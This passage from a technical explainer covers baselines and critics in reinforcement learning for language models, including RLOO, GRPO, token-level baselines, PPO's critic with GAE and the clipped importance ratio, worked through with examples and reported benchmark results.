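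RLOO, short for REINFORCE leave-one-out, uses completions that the training batch needs anyway. Wouter Kool and colleagues proposed the estimator in 2019, and Ahmadian and colleagues brought it to RLHF in *Back to Basics*. The program draws $k$ completions to a prompt, and each one's baseline is the average reward of the others:

$$b_i = \frac{1}{k-1} \sum_{j \neq i} r_j$$

The other completions are independent of completion $i$ given the prompt, so the gradient estimate remains unbiased. With four completions in the example, the averaged estimate is 0.25 for a batch of three A's and one B, 0.33 for two of each, and zero when all four agree. About 59 per cent of batches therefore push the policy towards A, and the rest leave it unchanged. Without a baseline, about the same share of batches pushed it towards B. The variance of the batch estimate is 0.019, compared with 0.014 when the baseline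 is the true mean, because the baseline here is estimated from only three samples.

The other drawback of RLOO is that each step covers fewer prompts. With 512 completions per step and eight per prompt, there is room for only 64 prompts. If the model always solves a prompt or never does, all eight rewards are equal and those completions contribute nothing to the gradient.

REINFORCE++ (Jian Hu and colleagues, 2025) uses the mean reward over the whole batch as its baseline and needs only one completion per prompt. Suppose half the problems in a batch are easy ones that the model solves 90 per cent of the time, and half are hard ones that it solves 10 per cent of the time. The baseline is then 0.5, so nearly every completion to an easy problem gets an advantage of 0.5 and nearly every completion to a hard one gets −0.5. These advantages mostly reflect the difficulty of the prompt rather than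 the quality of the completion. The effect of difficulty averages out over many samples, but it adds noise to each gradient estimate.

### The group mean and the leave-one-out mean

GRPO's group mean appears to break the condition for unbiasedness, since it includes the reward of the completion it adjusts. The damage turns out to be slight. Writing $\bar r$ for the mean of all $k$ rewards and $\bar r_{-i}$ for the mean without completion $i$,

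$$\bar r = \frac{r_i + (k-1)\,\bar r_{-i}}{k} \quad\Longrightarrow\quad r_i - \bar r = \frac{k-1}{k}\,\big(r_i - \bar r_{-i}\big)$$

Suppose four completions earn rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0. The group mean is 0.25, so the advantages are 0.75 for the success and −0.25 for each failure. A leave-one-out baseline instead uses the mean reward of the other three completions. The success then has a baseline of 0 and an advantage of 1, while each failure has a baseline of 1/3 and an advantage of −1/3. Each group-mean advantage is three quarters of the corresponding leave-one-out advantage.

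The expected gradient under the group mean is therefore $(k-1)/k$ times the true one, in the same direction. If every prompt has the same number of completions, multiplying the learning rate by $k/(k-1)$ corrects for this, and Adam largely cancels the factor anyway because it divides by the typical size of the gradient. The same algebra applies to the batch mean, with the number of completions in the batch in place of $k$. GRPO also divides the advantages by the group's standard deviation, which has separate effects.

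Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B-Base with both methods, and on the AMC23 competition problems GRPO peaked at 80.9 and RLOO at 74.5. Because of the identity, the choice of mean cannot explain that gap, so it must come from another difference, such as the division by the standard deviation, or from chance.

### A separate baseline for each token

The optimal baseline $b^*$ is hard to use on a language model. It requires the norm of each completion's score function, a vector with billions of entries, and it applies one number to every token. Li and colleagues propose a baseline for each position $t$ instead:

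$$B_t = \frac{\mathbb{E}[G_t\, W_t]}{\mathbb{E}[W_t]}, \qquad W_t = \sum_{j=1}^{t} \|s_j\|^2$$

Here $s_j$ is the score function of token $j$ and $G_t$ is the reward-to-go. If the only reward comes at the end, $G_t$ is the same at every position and only the weights $W_t$ change. The average gives more weight to completions that already contain many unlikely tokens.

Computing $\|s_j\|^2$ exactly would take a separate backward pass for each token. Li and colleagues replace it with the squared gradient with respect to the logits, the raw scores from which the model computes its token probabilities:

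$$\hat w_j = 1 - 2\,\pi_\theta(y_j \mid x, y_{<j}) + \sum_v \pi_\theta(v \mid x, y_{<j})^2$$

These probabilities are available as soon as the model has processed the text. If the model gives one token a probability of 0.9 and another 0.1, the weight is 0.02 when it picks the first and 1.62 when it picks the second. An earlier method, OPO, used completion length to approximate the squared norm. Li and colleagues found that completions of equal length varied widely on their measure, and that longer completions in a group could have lower totals than shorter ones. Training collapsed early when length was used as the weight.

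They tested the method on mathematics problems with checked answers, sampling 16 completions per prompt and taking one on-policy step per batch.

| Method | AIME 2025 | AIME 2024 | AMC23 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 25.3 | 31.4 | 80.9 | 90.5 |
| RLOO | 24.4 | 29.0 | 74.5 | 90.6 |
| One optimal baseline per prompt | 30.1 | 33.1 | 80.6 | 90.8 |
| Optimal Token Baseline | 30.3 | 37.3 | 85.1 | 93.4 |

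These are the peak scores Qwen3-8B-Base reached during training. In the runs with the other baselines, the gradient norm surged after hundreds of steps and the scores fell, while with the token baseline the norm stayed steady. Groups of four completions also performed about as well as groups of 32, while generating 66 per cent fewer tokens on ordinary problems and 68 per cent fewer when the model could run Python code over several turns.

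The experiments support the formula better than its derivation does. The exact per-token optimum contains inner products between the score functions of different tokens, which require too much computation. To remove them, Li and colleagues assume that they are positive. But the score function of a later token averages to zero given the text before it, so its inner product with any earlier token's score function also averages to zero and cannot be positive in every completion. The formula is therefore a plausible weighting scheme rather than a proven optimum.

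Li and colleagues also describe the bias from estimating $B_t$ within a group as negligible, like that of the group mean. The bias shrinks as the group grows. Including a completion in its own baseline multiplies its leave-one-out advantage by $1 - w_i/W$, where $w_i$ is the completion's weight and $W$ is the total weight. With equal weights, as in the group mean, this factor is the same for every completion and only shortens the gradient. With unequal weights, as in $B_t$, the advantages of completions that contain many unlikely tokens shrink most, so the gradient's direction changes too. This change in direction would be largest in groups of four, where the method saves the most. Leaving each completion out of its own average would remove the bias.

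### A baseline from one completion per prompt

Gong, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *BASIS*, try to give each prompt its own baseline without sampling it repeatedly during training. Before training starts, the program generates 64 completions to every prompt with the reference model and records the pass rate $\hat p$. It then predicts how the pass rate will rise as the policy improves, using the closed form of the optimal policy under a KL penalty. For pass/fail rewards this gives

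$$\hat V_\beta = \frac{\hat p\, e^{1/\beta}}{1 - \hat p + \hat p\, e^{1/\beta}}$$

The predicted pass rate is close to the reference model's when $\beta$ is large and approaches 100 per cent as $\beta$ shrinks. A prompt that the reference model solves 20 per cent of the time has a predicted rate of 65 per cent at $\beta = 0.5$. The training itself does not need a KL penalty, and Gong and colleagues used none. At each step the program sets $\beta$ to the value whose baselines best match the rewards in the current batch.

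The last step corrects the prediction for prompt $i$ with the rewards of the other prompts:

$$b_i = \hat V_i\; \frac{\sum_{j \neq i} \hat V_j\, r_j / \hat\sigma_j^2}{\sum_{j \neq i} \hat V_j^2 / \hat\sigma_j^2}, \qquad \hat\sigma_j^2 = \hat V_j (1 - \hat V_j)$$

The fraction compares the batch's actual rewards with those implied by the predictions. If rewards on the other prompts are about 10 per cent higher than predicted, the baseline for prompt $i$ rises by about 10 per cent.

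To measure how accurately each baseline estimates a prompt's pass rate, Gong and colleagues approximated the true rate from 256 completions by a partly trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The mean squared error of BASIS was 69 per cent below that of the batch mean, and lower than those of GRPO and RLOO with eight completions per prompt. The batch mean's error was nearly twice as large in the batches with the most varied prompts as in those with the most uniform ones. GRPO's baseline has a lower error than RLOO's because it averages one more reward, yet the two give proportional advantages. This accuracy is therefore a fair test of a baseline only when the baseline excludes the completion's own reward.

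They then trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO and two variants: GPG, which drops PPO's importance ratio, and GSPO, which computes the ratio for the whole completion. Every run used 512 completions per step. BASIS ran for 150 steps and the others for 300. The figures are average accuracies on seven mathematics benchmarks, with training time in brackets.

| Update rule | Eight completions, group mean | One completion, no baseline | One completion, batch mean | One completion, BASIS |
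|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 47.1 (15.5 h) | 19.2 (20.7 h) | 43.1 (17.7 h) | 47.3 (8.3 h) |
| GPG | 49.2 (14.0 h) | 22.7 (18.6 h) | 46.3 (12.9 h) | 48.3 (6.4 h) |
| GSPO | 50.2 (14.4 h) | 45.8 (13.0 h) | 49.5 (13.0 h) | 48.1 (7.2 h) |

BASIS comes close to the eight-completion runs in about half the time. Its lead over the plain batch mean is less certain, because the batch mean did better under GSPO, though with twice as many steps. The time saved also excludes preparation, which requires 64 completions for each of 17,398 prompts, or about 1.1 million in total. BASIS generates only 76,800 during training, less than a fourteenth as many. Gong and colleagues report that the preparation took a few hours on the same machine, and they consider it a small overhead because many runs shared the results. For a single training run, it would use up a good part of the seven hours saved.

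Choosing $\beta$ from all the rewards in the batch, including the completion's own, brings back a mild form of the independence problem. Gong and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantees do not cover this and suggest choosing $\beta$ from the previous batch instead.

### Effects beyond variance

Chung and colleagues tested the usual explanation of baselines, that they help by reducing variance, by comparing baselines that give the same variance. Since $V(b)$ is a parabola around $b^*$, two baselines at equal distances above and below $b^*$ give gradient estimates with equal variance. In the two-completion example, 10.8 and 9.6 both give a variance of 0.058 and an expected gradient of 0.16. Sampling the worse answer B with a baseline of 10.8 yields an estimate of 0.64, which makes B less likely, whereas a baseline of 9.6 yields −0.32, which makes B more likely.

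Most rewards are above a low baseline, so the policy becomes more likely to repeat the actions it has just sampled. Chung and colleagues call this committal behaviour. With a high baseline, most sampled actions become less likely, and the policy keeps trying alternatives for longer. Their main test had three actions with rewards of 1, 0.7 and 0, and a starting policy that chose the best action less than 1 per cent of the time. With a baseline 0.5 above the minimum-variance baseline, all 15 runs ended on the best action. Some runs settled on the second-best action when the baseline was 0.5 below the minimum-variance value, and some did so when it was exactly at that value. With the mean reward as the baseline, every run ended on the best action.

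They also proved that, in a problem of this kind, a policy trained with the minimum-variance baseline can converge to the wrong action, while one trained with a higher-variance baseline, set between the best and second-best rewards, always converges to the right one. They saw a similar pattern in a navigation task on a ten-by-ten grid, where the agent trained with the lowest baseline ended up unable to reach any goal.

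In *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization*, Mei, Chung and colleagues (2023) prove that subtracting the true mean reward makes the method they study converge to the best action with probability 1, given a suitable learning rate. Without a baseline, it can fail to converge to that action. The variance is unbounded in both cases, so lower variance cannot explain the difference. They attribute it to smaller updates, which keep the best action from becoming so rare that the policy stops sampling it.

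Both sets of proofs concern the natural policy gradient, which rescales the gradient to account for how strongly each weight affects the policy's probabilities. In these small problems, it divides each update by the probability of the sampled action, so a rare action can cause a very large step. Language-model training normally uses the ordinary gradient, whose variance stays bounded in the same problems. Chung and colleagues prove that the ordinary gradient converges to the better action when there are two actions, although in their simulations a policy with a negative baseline could stay near the wrong one for a long time. The argument about signs still applies to language-model training, because a positive advantage makes the sampled text more likely under any of these rules.

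Committal behaviour could also explain the results of Gong and colleagues' runs without a baseline. With rewards of 1 and 0, no advantage in those runs is negative, so successful responses are reinforced and failures have no effect. Under GRPO, the model's average score on tests of coding, general knowledge and instruction following fell from 68.2 before training to 60.9 after it. Gong and colleagues attribute the collapse to noisy value estimates, but removing the baseline changes both the noise and the signs of the advantages, so either explanation fits. Comparing two baselines with equal gradient variance, one above the optimum and one below it, would separate the explanations.

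Li and colleagues' results bear on the warning against minimising variance. When the unlikely completions are also the worse ones, their weighting puts the baseline below the mean, which Chung and colleagues found risky. Li and colleagues' training was still more stable than training with the group mean as the baseline. The measured evidence for language models therefore still favours reducing variance, though it comes from mathematics problems and from models that already solved many of them.

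## PPO's critic: predicting reward token by token

A group mean gives each prompt one baseline, so every token in a completion has the same advantage. PPO's critic instead gives each token its own baseline by predicting the reward from the text written so far.

### What the critic predicts and how it learns

The critic takes in the prompt $x$ and the completion tokens before position $t$, written $y_{<t}$, and outputs one number, $V_\phi(x, y_{<t})$, where $\phi$ stands for the critic's weights. This number estimates the average reward still to come if the current policy wrote the rest of the completion. A single pass over a finished completion produces a prediction at every position.

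Developers usually build the critic from a language model they already have. According to Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *VinePPO*, they often start from the supervised fine-tuned policy, or from the reward model if there is one, and replace the layer that outputs token probabilities with one that outputs a single number. The critic then trains alongside the policy by minimising its squared error against the rewards that followed:

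$$L(\phi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \tfrac{1}{2}\big(V_\phi(x, y_{<t}) - G_t\big)^2\right]$$

Here $G_t$ is the reward-to-go. Squared error is smallest at the mean, so the critic learns an average even though each target is a single outcome. If the policy would finish a half-written solution correctly seven times in ten, the possible targets are 1 and 0, and the best prediction is 0.7. The same half-written solution almost never comes up twice, so the critic has to generalise from similar texts, and the correct prediction keeps changing as the policy improves.

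Subtracting the critic's prediction from before token $t$ as a baseline leaves the expected gradient unchanged, even if the prediction is inaccurate. But PPO usually also uses the critic's later predictions in place of part of the reward, and errors in those predictions bias the gradient.

### Generalised advantage estimation

Generalised advantage estimation (GAE) combines the two uses. Write $V_t$ for the critic's prediction just before token $t$, with $V_{T+1} = 0$ once the text has ended. In the form that Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, give for PPO, but without discounting, the advantage of token $t$ is

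$$\delta_t = r_t + V_{t+1} - V_t, \qquad \hat A_t = \sum_{l=0}^{T-t} \lambda^l\, \delta_{t+l}$$

The prediction error $\delta_t$ is the change in expected reward when token $t$ is added. The parameter $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, sets how much later prediction errors count towards the token's advantage.

Take a completion of three tokens with a final reward of 1 and critic values of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9.

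| Token | Critic value before it | Prediction error | Advantage, λ = 1 | Advantage, λ = 0.95 | Advantage, λ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.475 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.395 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

At $\lambda = 1$ the intermediate predictions cancel, leaving $G_t - V_t$, the actual reward minus the baseline. At $\lambda = 0$ each token's advantage is its own prediction error, so token 2, which raised the critic's prediction most, gets the most credit.

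Suppose the same text had ended with a reward of 0. The last prediction error becomes −0.9. The advantages are −0.5, −0.6 and −0.9 at $\lambda = 1$, and 0.1, 0.3 and −0.9 at $\lambda = 0$. With $\lambda = 0$, training still reinforces the first two tokens and discourages only the third. If the critic's predictions are right, this is better than $\lambda = 1$, because the first two tokens were good choices and the bad ending would only add noise to their advantages.

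Suppose the critic predicts a value of 0.9 before token 3, but the true value is 0.5. Token 2 then lowered the expected reward by 0.1, yet at $\lambda = 0$ its advantage is 0.3 every time, and more sampling cannot correct this. At $\lambda = 1$, the mistaken 0.9 does not enter token 2's advantage. Lowering $\lambda$ therefore reduces the variance that comes from the rest of the completion but adds bias from the critic's mistakes.

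A common setting is $\lambda = 0.95$, but its effect depends heavily on the length of the text. *VAPO* (2025) points out that $0.95^{100} \approx 0.006$, so a prediction error 100 tokens later has almost no weight. In a 3,000-token solution, the advantages of the opening tokens depend almost entirely on how the critic's predictions change over the next hundred tokens. The correctness of the final answer affects them only indirectly, through what the critic has learned from earlier batches.

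### Separate from the clip

The critic and the clip are separate parts of PPO. The clipped objective multiplies the importance ratio by an advantage and works with any estimate of that advantage. Schulman and colleagues mention GAE as one example of an estimator that uses a learned value function. A2C (advantage actor-critic), one of the methods they compare with PPO, uses a critic without the clip, while GRPO keeps the clip and drops the critic.

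Many PPO implementations also limit how far the critic's predictions can move in one update. This value clipping is sometimes confused with PPO's clipping of the importance ratio, but it applies only to the critic's training.

### The memory cost

A critic adds one more model to train. Kazemnejad and colleagues put the memory needed for a 7-billion-parameter critic and its optimiser at 112 gigabytes. That is 16 bytes per parameter, which fits the usual arrangement with Adam of 2 bytes each for the weight and its gradient, and 12 for a high-precision copy of the weight and two running averages. A frozen model of the same size needs only its weights, about 14 gigabytes.

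| Setting | With a critic | Without a critic |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF: learned reward model and KL penalty | 4 models, 252 GB | 3 models, 140 GB |
| RLVR with a KL penalty | 3 models, 238 GB | 2 models, 126 GB |
| RLVR without a KL penalty | 2 models, 224 GB | 1 model, 112 GB |

These totals exclude working memory and any extra copy of the policy that a separate program uses to generate text. The sampling policy adds no model to the totals, because its token probabilities can be stored with the batch. The critic also takes time, since it needs a forward pass to predict and a forward and backward pass to learn.

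### How accurate critics are

Kazemnejad and colleagues tested whether the critic's predictions justify the resources it uses. They trained DeepSeekMath 7B with PPO on MATH, a dataset of competition problems, after an extensive search for good settings. At each reasoning step in a solution, they sampled 256 continuations from the policy and took the average reward as the true value. The critic's predictions were rarely within 0.05 of that value early in training, but were about 65 per cent of the time by the end of training. Its errors were larger for later steps in a solution. They suggest that early steps resemble text from training, which the critic can memorise, while later steps vary more.

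They also gave the critic five possible next steps from the same point and checked whether it valued the best one highest. For most of training, it did little better than the one-in-five rate expected by chance. Yet its explained variance was between 0.7 and 0.9, which normally indicates a well-trained critic. Both results could hold if the critic mostly learned to tell easy problems from hard ones. Problem difficulty accounts for much of the variation in reward across a batch, but a per-prompt mean provides the same information, and knowing the difficulty does not help compare two steps in one solution.

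Their alternative, VinePPO, drops the critic and keeps the rest of PPO. At each reasoning step, the policy writes nine extra continuations, and their average reward serves as the value. Every token in a step gets the same advantage, which is the value after the step minus the value before it. This is the $\lambda = 0$ formula, but it is unbiased here because the sampled values are unbiased. These estimates were within 0.05 of the true value 70 to 90 per cent of the time. Sampling does better on this measure when the outcome is already settled, because nine passes or failures nearly always match a true value of 0 or 1 but cannot average to within 0.05 of one half. The ranking test is better evidence, and VinePPO did well on it throughout training.

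The extra continuations made each training iteration take up to twice as long for the 7-billion-parameter model and up to five times as long for RhoMath 1.1B. VinePPO still reached PPO's best accuracy in less total training time, about 1.5 times as fast for the larger model and 3 times as fast for the smaller. The two methods differed only in their value estimates, so the critic's inaccuracy was evidently limiting PPO's performance.

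### Repairing the critic for long reasoning

*What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* (Yuan, Yue and colleagues, 2025) reports a more drastic failure. The researchers used standard PPO to train a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to write long chains of thought, the intermediate reasoning before an answer. The model's completions soon became much shorter, and its accuracy fell too.

Yuan and colleagues traced the collapse to starting the critic from the reward model. A reward model learns to score finished text, and theirs gave lower scores to less complete text. A critic that starts from this model therefore predicts higher reward as the completion grows, even if the new tokens contribute nothing. If the prediction rises by 0.01 per token and $\lambda = 0.95$, this adds about 0.2 to the advantage of a token far from the end, but only 0.08 to that of the tenth token from the end, ignoring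 the final reward. The researchers argue that this false credit for early tokens pushes the policy towards short answers.

Their remedy is to pretrain the critic before reinforcement learning begins, by freezing the policy, sampling completions from it and training the critic on the actual rewards. Completions then no longer collapsed in length. The amount of pretraining also mattered. After 100 steps of reinforcement learning, the model solved 20.6 per cent of problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, with 50 steps of critic pretraining, 30.1 per cent with 100, and 25.1 per cent with 150.

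Yuan and colleagues also changed the critic's training targets. PPO implementations often train the critic towards $\hat A_t + V_t$ instead of $G_t$. With $\lambda$ below 1, this target includes the critic's own later predictions and multiplies the final reward by $\lambda^{T-t}$, so the critic learns almost nothing from the outcome at early positions in a long text. They set $\lambda = 1$ for the critic's targets and kept a lower $\lambda$ for the policy's advantages. They call the combination VC-PPO, for value-calibrated PPO.

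| Method | AIME accuracy, 8,000-token context |
|---|---|
| PPO | 5.6 |
| GRPO | 35.8 |
| VC-PPO with one shared λ | 29.4 |
| VC-PPO | 41.9 |

With a 16,000-token context, VC-PPO reached 48.8 and GRPO 38.9. The experiments do not fully separate the effects of the two repairs. The run with a shared $\lambda$ and a run with $\lambda = 1$ for both policy and critic have identical scores on AIME and on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, so they are probably the same run. If so, the gain from 29.4 to 41.9 comes from lowering the policy's $\lambda$, and no run measures the harm from a critic target with $\lambda = 0.95$ alone.

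A wrong critic biases the policy gradient whenever $\lambda$ is below 1. Yuan and colleagues claim that any critic can supply the policy's advantages without adding bias, but their derivation removes only the baseline $V_t$. The critic's later predictions stay in the formula, and they depend on the token being evaluated.

*VAPO*, also from ByteDance, keeps both repairs and makes the policy's $\lambda$ depend on the completion's length $l$:

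$$\lambda = 1 - \frac{1}{\alpha\, l}$$

The constant $\alpha$ sets the balance between bias and variance. Because $\lambda^l$ is approximately $e^{-1/\alpha}$, the share of the final reward that reaches the first token is about the same whether the completion has 200 tokens or 20,000. With $\alpha = 1.5$, that share is about half.

VAPO raised a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model's score on AIME 2024 to 60.4, compared with about 5 for standard PPO. It also beat DAPO, a critic-free refinement of GRPO, by more than 10 points. A system with a repaired critic can therefore perform very well, but VAPO also adds a loss that directly imitates correct answers, so its lead over DAPO doesn't isolate the critic's contribution.

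### Cheaper sources of value estimates

Two methods from 2026 avoid training a full-sized critic during the run. *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (Choi, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) introduces POISE, which uses a linear regression to predict the average reward for a prompt. The regression's inputs, about 5,000 for Qwen3-4B, are the policy's internal states (the vectors it computes while processing text) and measures of its uncertainty about its next tokens. To keep the baseline independent of the completion it adjusts, POISE samples two completions and predicts each one's baseline from the internal states of the other. Without this precaution, the average score on seven mathematics benchmarks was 40.7 instead of 50.1.

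PPO with a full token-level critic scored 49.3 on the same benchmarks. In training across six kinds of task, POISE averaged 58.10 to PPO's 57.24 with Qwen3-4B, and 49.92 to PPO's 49.33 with OLMo-3-7B. These differences are too small to establish that POISE is better. With Qwen3-4B, its entire lead comes from two logic benchmarks, and PPO was slightly ahead on the other fifteen. Still, a linear regression that needs almost no compute performed about as well as a critic as large as the policy, even though it predicts one value per prompt rather than one per token.

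*V0.5* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) instead uses one pretrained value model, $V_0$, for many policies. $V_0$ predicts a policy's chance of success on a new prompt from 256 recent prompts and the rewards the policy earned on them. Its weights stay frozen as the policy changes, because updating these prompts and rewards is enough to show the policy's progress. Pretraining took about 40 hours on 128 GPUs.

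A frozen model can be badly wrong about unfamiliar prompts, so V0.5 checks its prediction $V$ against the mean reward $\bar r$ of $k$ completions and blends the two:

$$b = w\,\bar r + (1-w)\,V, \qquad w = \frac{\Delta^2}{\Delta^2 + 1/k}, \qquad \Delta^2 = \max\!\Big(0,\ (\bar r - V)^2 - \tfrac{1}{k}\Big)$$

Rewards here are 1 or −1. Suppose the model predicts a mean reward of 0.2 and four completions average 0.5. Chance could explain the gap, so $w = 0$ and the baseline is 0.2. If the model instead predicts 0.8 and the completions average −0.5, $w$ is 0.85 and the baseline is −0.31, much closer to the observed mean. When the prediction and the observed mean disagree, the program can also sample more completions, up to 16.

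With Qwen3-4B, V0.5 outperformed GRPO and DAPO on six mathematics benchmarks. With fixed groups of four or eight completions per prompt, it still beat GRPO with 16, but training failed to converge with one or two. The shared critic reduces the need for repeated sampling but does not remove it. Like POISE, it does not assign credit to individual tokens.

### When token-level credit helps

A token-level critic can improve on a per-prompt mean only if the expected reward changes during the completion. Suppose the policy solves a problem half the time, and by the middle of a solution its chance of success is either 0.9 or 0.1. With the per-prompt mean of 0.5 as the baseline, the variance of the advantage is 0.25 at every token. An accurate critic at $\lambda = 1$ lowers it to 0.09 for tokens in the second half but is no better than the mean at the first token. Short answers leave little room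 for such changes. Even in the MATH solutions that Kazemnejad and colleagues examined, most reasoning steps hardly affected the chance of success, so the possible gain comes from a few decisive steps.

Intermediate rewards strengthen the case for a critic. Suppose an agent earns 1 for each of three subtasks and completes each with probability 0.8. The expected total reward is 2.4, but after two subtasks the expected remaining reward is only 0.8. If the agent completes the third, a critic that predicts this 0.8 gives the tokens for that subtask an advantage of 0.2. Subtracting the per-prompt mean of 2.4 from the reward-to-go of 1 would instead give them −1.4, heavily penalizing them even though the subtask succeeded.

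Repeated sampling is also slow for agents that work over many turns, because one attempt at a programming task can take far longer than another and GRPO cannot compute an advantage until the whole group has finished. In *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, Hou, Li and colleagues (2026) therefore return to a critic and one completion per prompt. Their method, SAO, updates the critic twice for every policy update, relies on extensive pretraining, and freezes the critic's attention layers, where the team had found most of the instability.

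SAO also changes how GAE handles text that the policy did not write, such as the output of a test program. It connects the last token of one action directly to the first token of the next, so 2,000 tokens of test output do not add 2,000 steps of $\lambda$ decay. Hou and colleagues say that this filters out the randomness of the environment's feedback. It can filter out only part of it, because the critic's prediction for the next action still depends on the test output.

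On SWE-Bench Verified, a benchmark of real software repairs, SAO raised Qwen3-30B-A3B's score from 23.0 to 29.8 per cent, compared with 27.0 for GRPO with the same treatment of outdated completions. The gap between the two methods is 14 tasks out of 500, too few to settle which is better. On the mathematics benchmark BeyondAIME, where the model could run Python code, SAO scored 74.8 and GRPO 70.8. Hou and colleagues also report using SAO to train GLM-5.2, an open model with 750 billion parameters. In their setting, a version of VAPO without SAO's changes collapsed early, so VAPO's fixes do not work in every setting.

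*Li²SAO* (2026) tests the same approach without the pretrained critic, which is not public. GRPO did better on single-turn reasoning, and the critic-based method did better on multi-turn agent tasks, though it lagged well behind early in training, when the critic was still inaccurate. VAPO succeeded on single-turn mathematics with a pretrained critic, so task type only partly explains these results. For short or single-turn tasks with one final reward, a per-prompt mean is usually enough if sampling takes little compute, and a critic is worth the extra compute only if it is accurate from the start. *Li²SAO* proposes training the policy on group-relative advantages while the critic learns, then switching to GAE with one completion per prompt.

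## PPO's reuse of a batch and its clipped ratio

REINFORCE computes advantages with a critic or a group mean, takes one gradient step, and then needs a new batch. Generating a batch requires a lot of compute when the completions are long solutions to hard problems, so PPO takes several steps on each batch.

### One PPO iteration

1. The current policy, which now becomes the sampling policy, generates a batch of completions, and the grader scores them.
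2. The training program stores the log-probability that the sampling policy gave to each generated token. These numbers stay fixed for the rest of the iteration.
3. The program computes an advantage for every token.
4. It shuffles the batch, splits it into minibatches and takes one gradient step on each. A complete pass through the batch is an epoch.
5. It repeats step 4 for a set number of epochs, then discards the batch and starts again with the updated policy.

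With 512 completions, minibatches of 128 and two epochs, the program makes eight updates per batch, and only the first is strictly on-policy. *Reusing Past Samples in Proximal Policy Optimization* (Montenegro, Venturelli and colleagues, 2026) describes the distinction between on-policy and off-policy methods as a spectrum. Researchers conventionally count PPO as on-policy because it never carries completions over to the next iteration.

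### Why REINFORCE cannot simply repeat its step

After one update, the batch no longer comes from the current policy, so the REINFORCE estimate is biased. In the earlier two-completion example, the policy produced A with probability 0.8 and B with probability 0.2. With the mean reward as the baseline, their advantages were 0.2 and −0.8. Let $p$ be the probability of A after some updates. If the program keeps using samples from the original policy, the average REINFORCE gradient is

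$$0.8 \times 0.2 \times (1-p) + 0.2 \times (-0.8) \times (-p) = 0.16$$

The true gradient is $p(1-p)$, which equals 0.16 at the start and 0.0099 when $p$ reaches 0.99. By then the repeated step is 16 times too large, and it keeps pushing the policy towards certainty. A is the better answer here, but when noise makes a batch favour a worse answer, repeated steps push the policy towards that answer in the same way. Schulman and colleagues call the repetition poorly justified and report that it often caused destructively large updates.

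The remedy is to weight each sample by how much more or less likely it has become. For a token, the importance ratio is

$$\rho_t(\theta) = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\theta_{\mathrm{old}}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})} = \exp\big(\log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log \pi_{\theta_{\mathrm{old}}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\big)$$

The program subtracts the stored log-probability from the current one and exponentiates. It then differentiates $\rho_t \hat A_t$ where REINFORCE would differentiate $\hat A_t \log \pi_\theta$. Because $\nabla_\theta \rho_t = \rho_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$, each sample's contribution is the REINFORCE gradient times the ratio. In the example, the ratios are $p/0.8$ for A and $(1-p)/0.2$ for B, and the average gradient becomes

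$$0.2\,p(1-p) + 0.8\,p(1-p) = p(1-p)$$

This is the true gradient at every value of $p$, because the correction is exact when the whole completion is a single action. PPO corrects each token separately, which is only approximate. Döring, Schmidt and colleagues explain in *An Approximate Ascent Approach To Prove Convergence of PPO* (2026) that an exact correction for one token would multiply its ratio by those of all earlier tokens and would use the current policy's advantages. If all 500 tokens of a completion had a ratio of 1.02, the product would be about 20,000, and that completion would dominate the batch. PPO uses only the token's own ratio and the sampling policy's advantages, which introduces some bias but greatly reduces variance.

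### Conservative policy iteration and TRPO

The average of $\rho_t \hat A_t$ over the batch is called the surrogate objective. Schulman and colleagues trace it to conservative policy iteration, which Sham Kakade and John Langford published in 2002. Raising the surrogate is safe only near the sampling policy. Montenegro and colleagues give the usual guarantee, which has the form

$$J(\theta) - J(\theta_{\mathrm{old}}) \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{old}}\big[\rho_t A_t\big] - c\; \mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{old}}\big[D_{\mathrm{TV}}(\pi_\theta, \pi_{\theta_{\mathrm{old}}})\big]$$

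$D_{\mathrm{TV}}$ is the total variation distance, half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. If the policy moves too far, the subtracted term can outweigh any gain in the surrogate. The factor $c$ grows without limit as the discount factor approaches 1. Language-model training normally omits discounting, so the inequality explains why the policy should stay close to the old one but does not provide a usable step size.

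Trust Region Policy Optimization (TRPO), which Schulman and others introduced in 2015, turns this idea into a constraint by maximising the surrogate while keeping the average KL divergence between the sampling policy and the new policy below a fixed limit. The trust region is the set of policies within that limit. Its centre is the sampling policy, which, unlike the reference model in RLHF, changes with every batch.

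TRPO solves the constrained problem using a linear approximation of the surrogate and a quadratic approximation of the constraint. The theory behind TRPO suggests a penalty instead of a constraint, but Schulman and colleagues say that no single penalty coefficient works well across problems, or even throughout one run. TRPO also does not work with dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training, or with a network shared by the policy and the critic. PPO is designed to give similar protection using ordinary gradient steps.

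### When the clip is inactive

Before the first update on a batch, the current and sampling policies are identical, so every importance ratio is 1. The gradient of $\rho_t \hat A_t$ is then exactly $\hat A_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$, the ordinary policy gradient. If the program takes only one step per batch, the ratios used are always 1 and the clip has no effect. Shengyi Huang and colleagues pointed this out in their 2022 paper *A2C Is a Special Case of PPO*, and Döring and colleagues describe each PPO iteration as one A2C step followed by increasingly biased steps.

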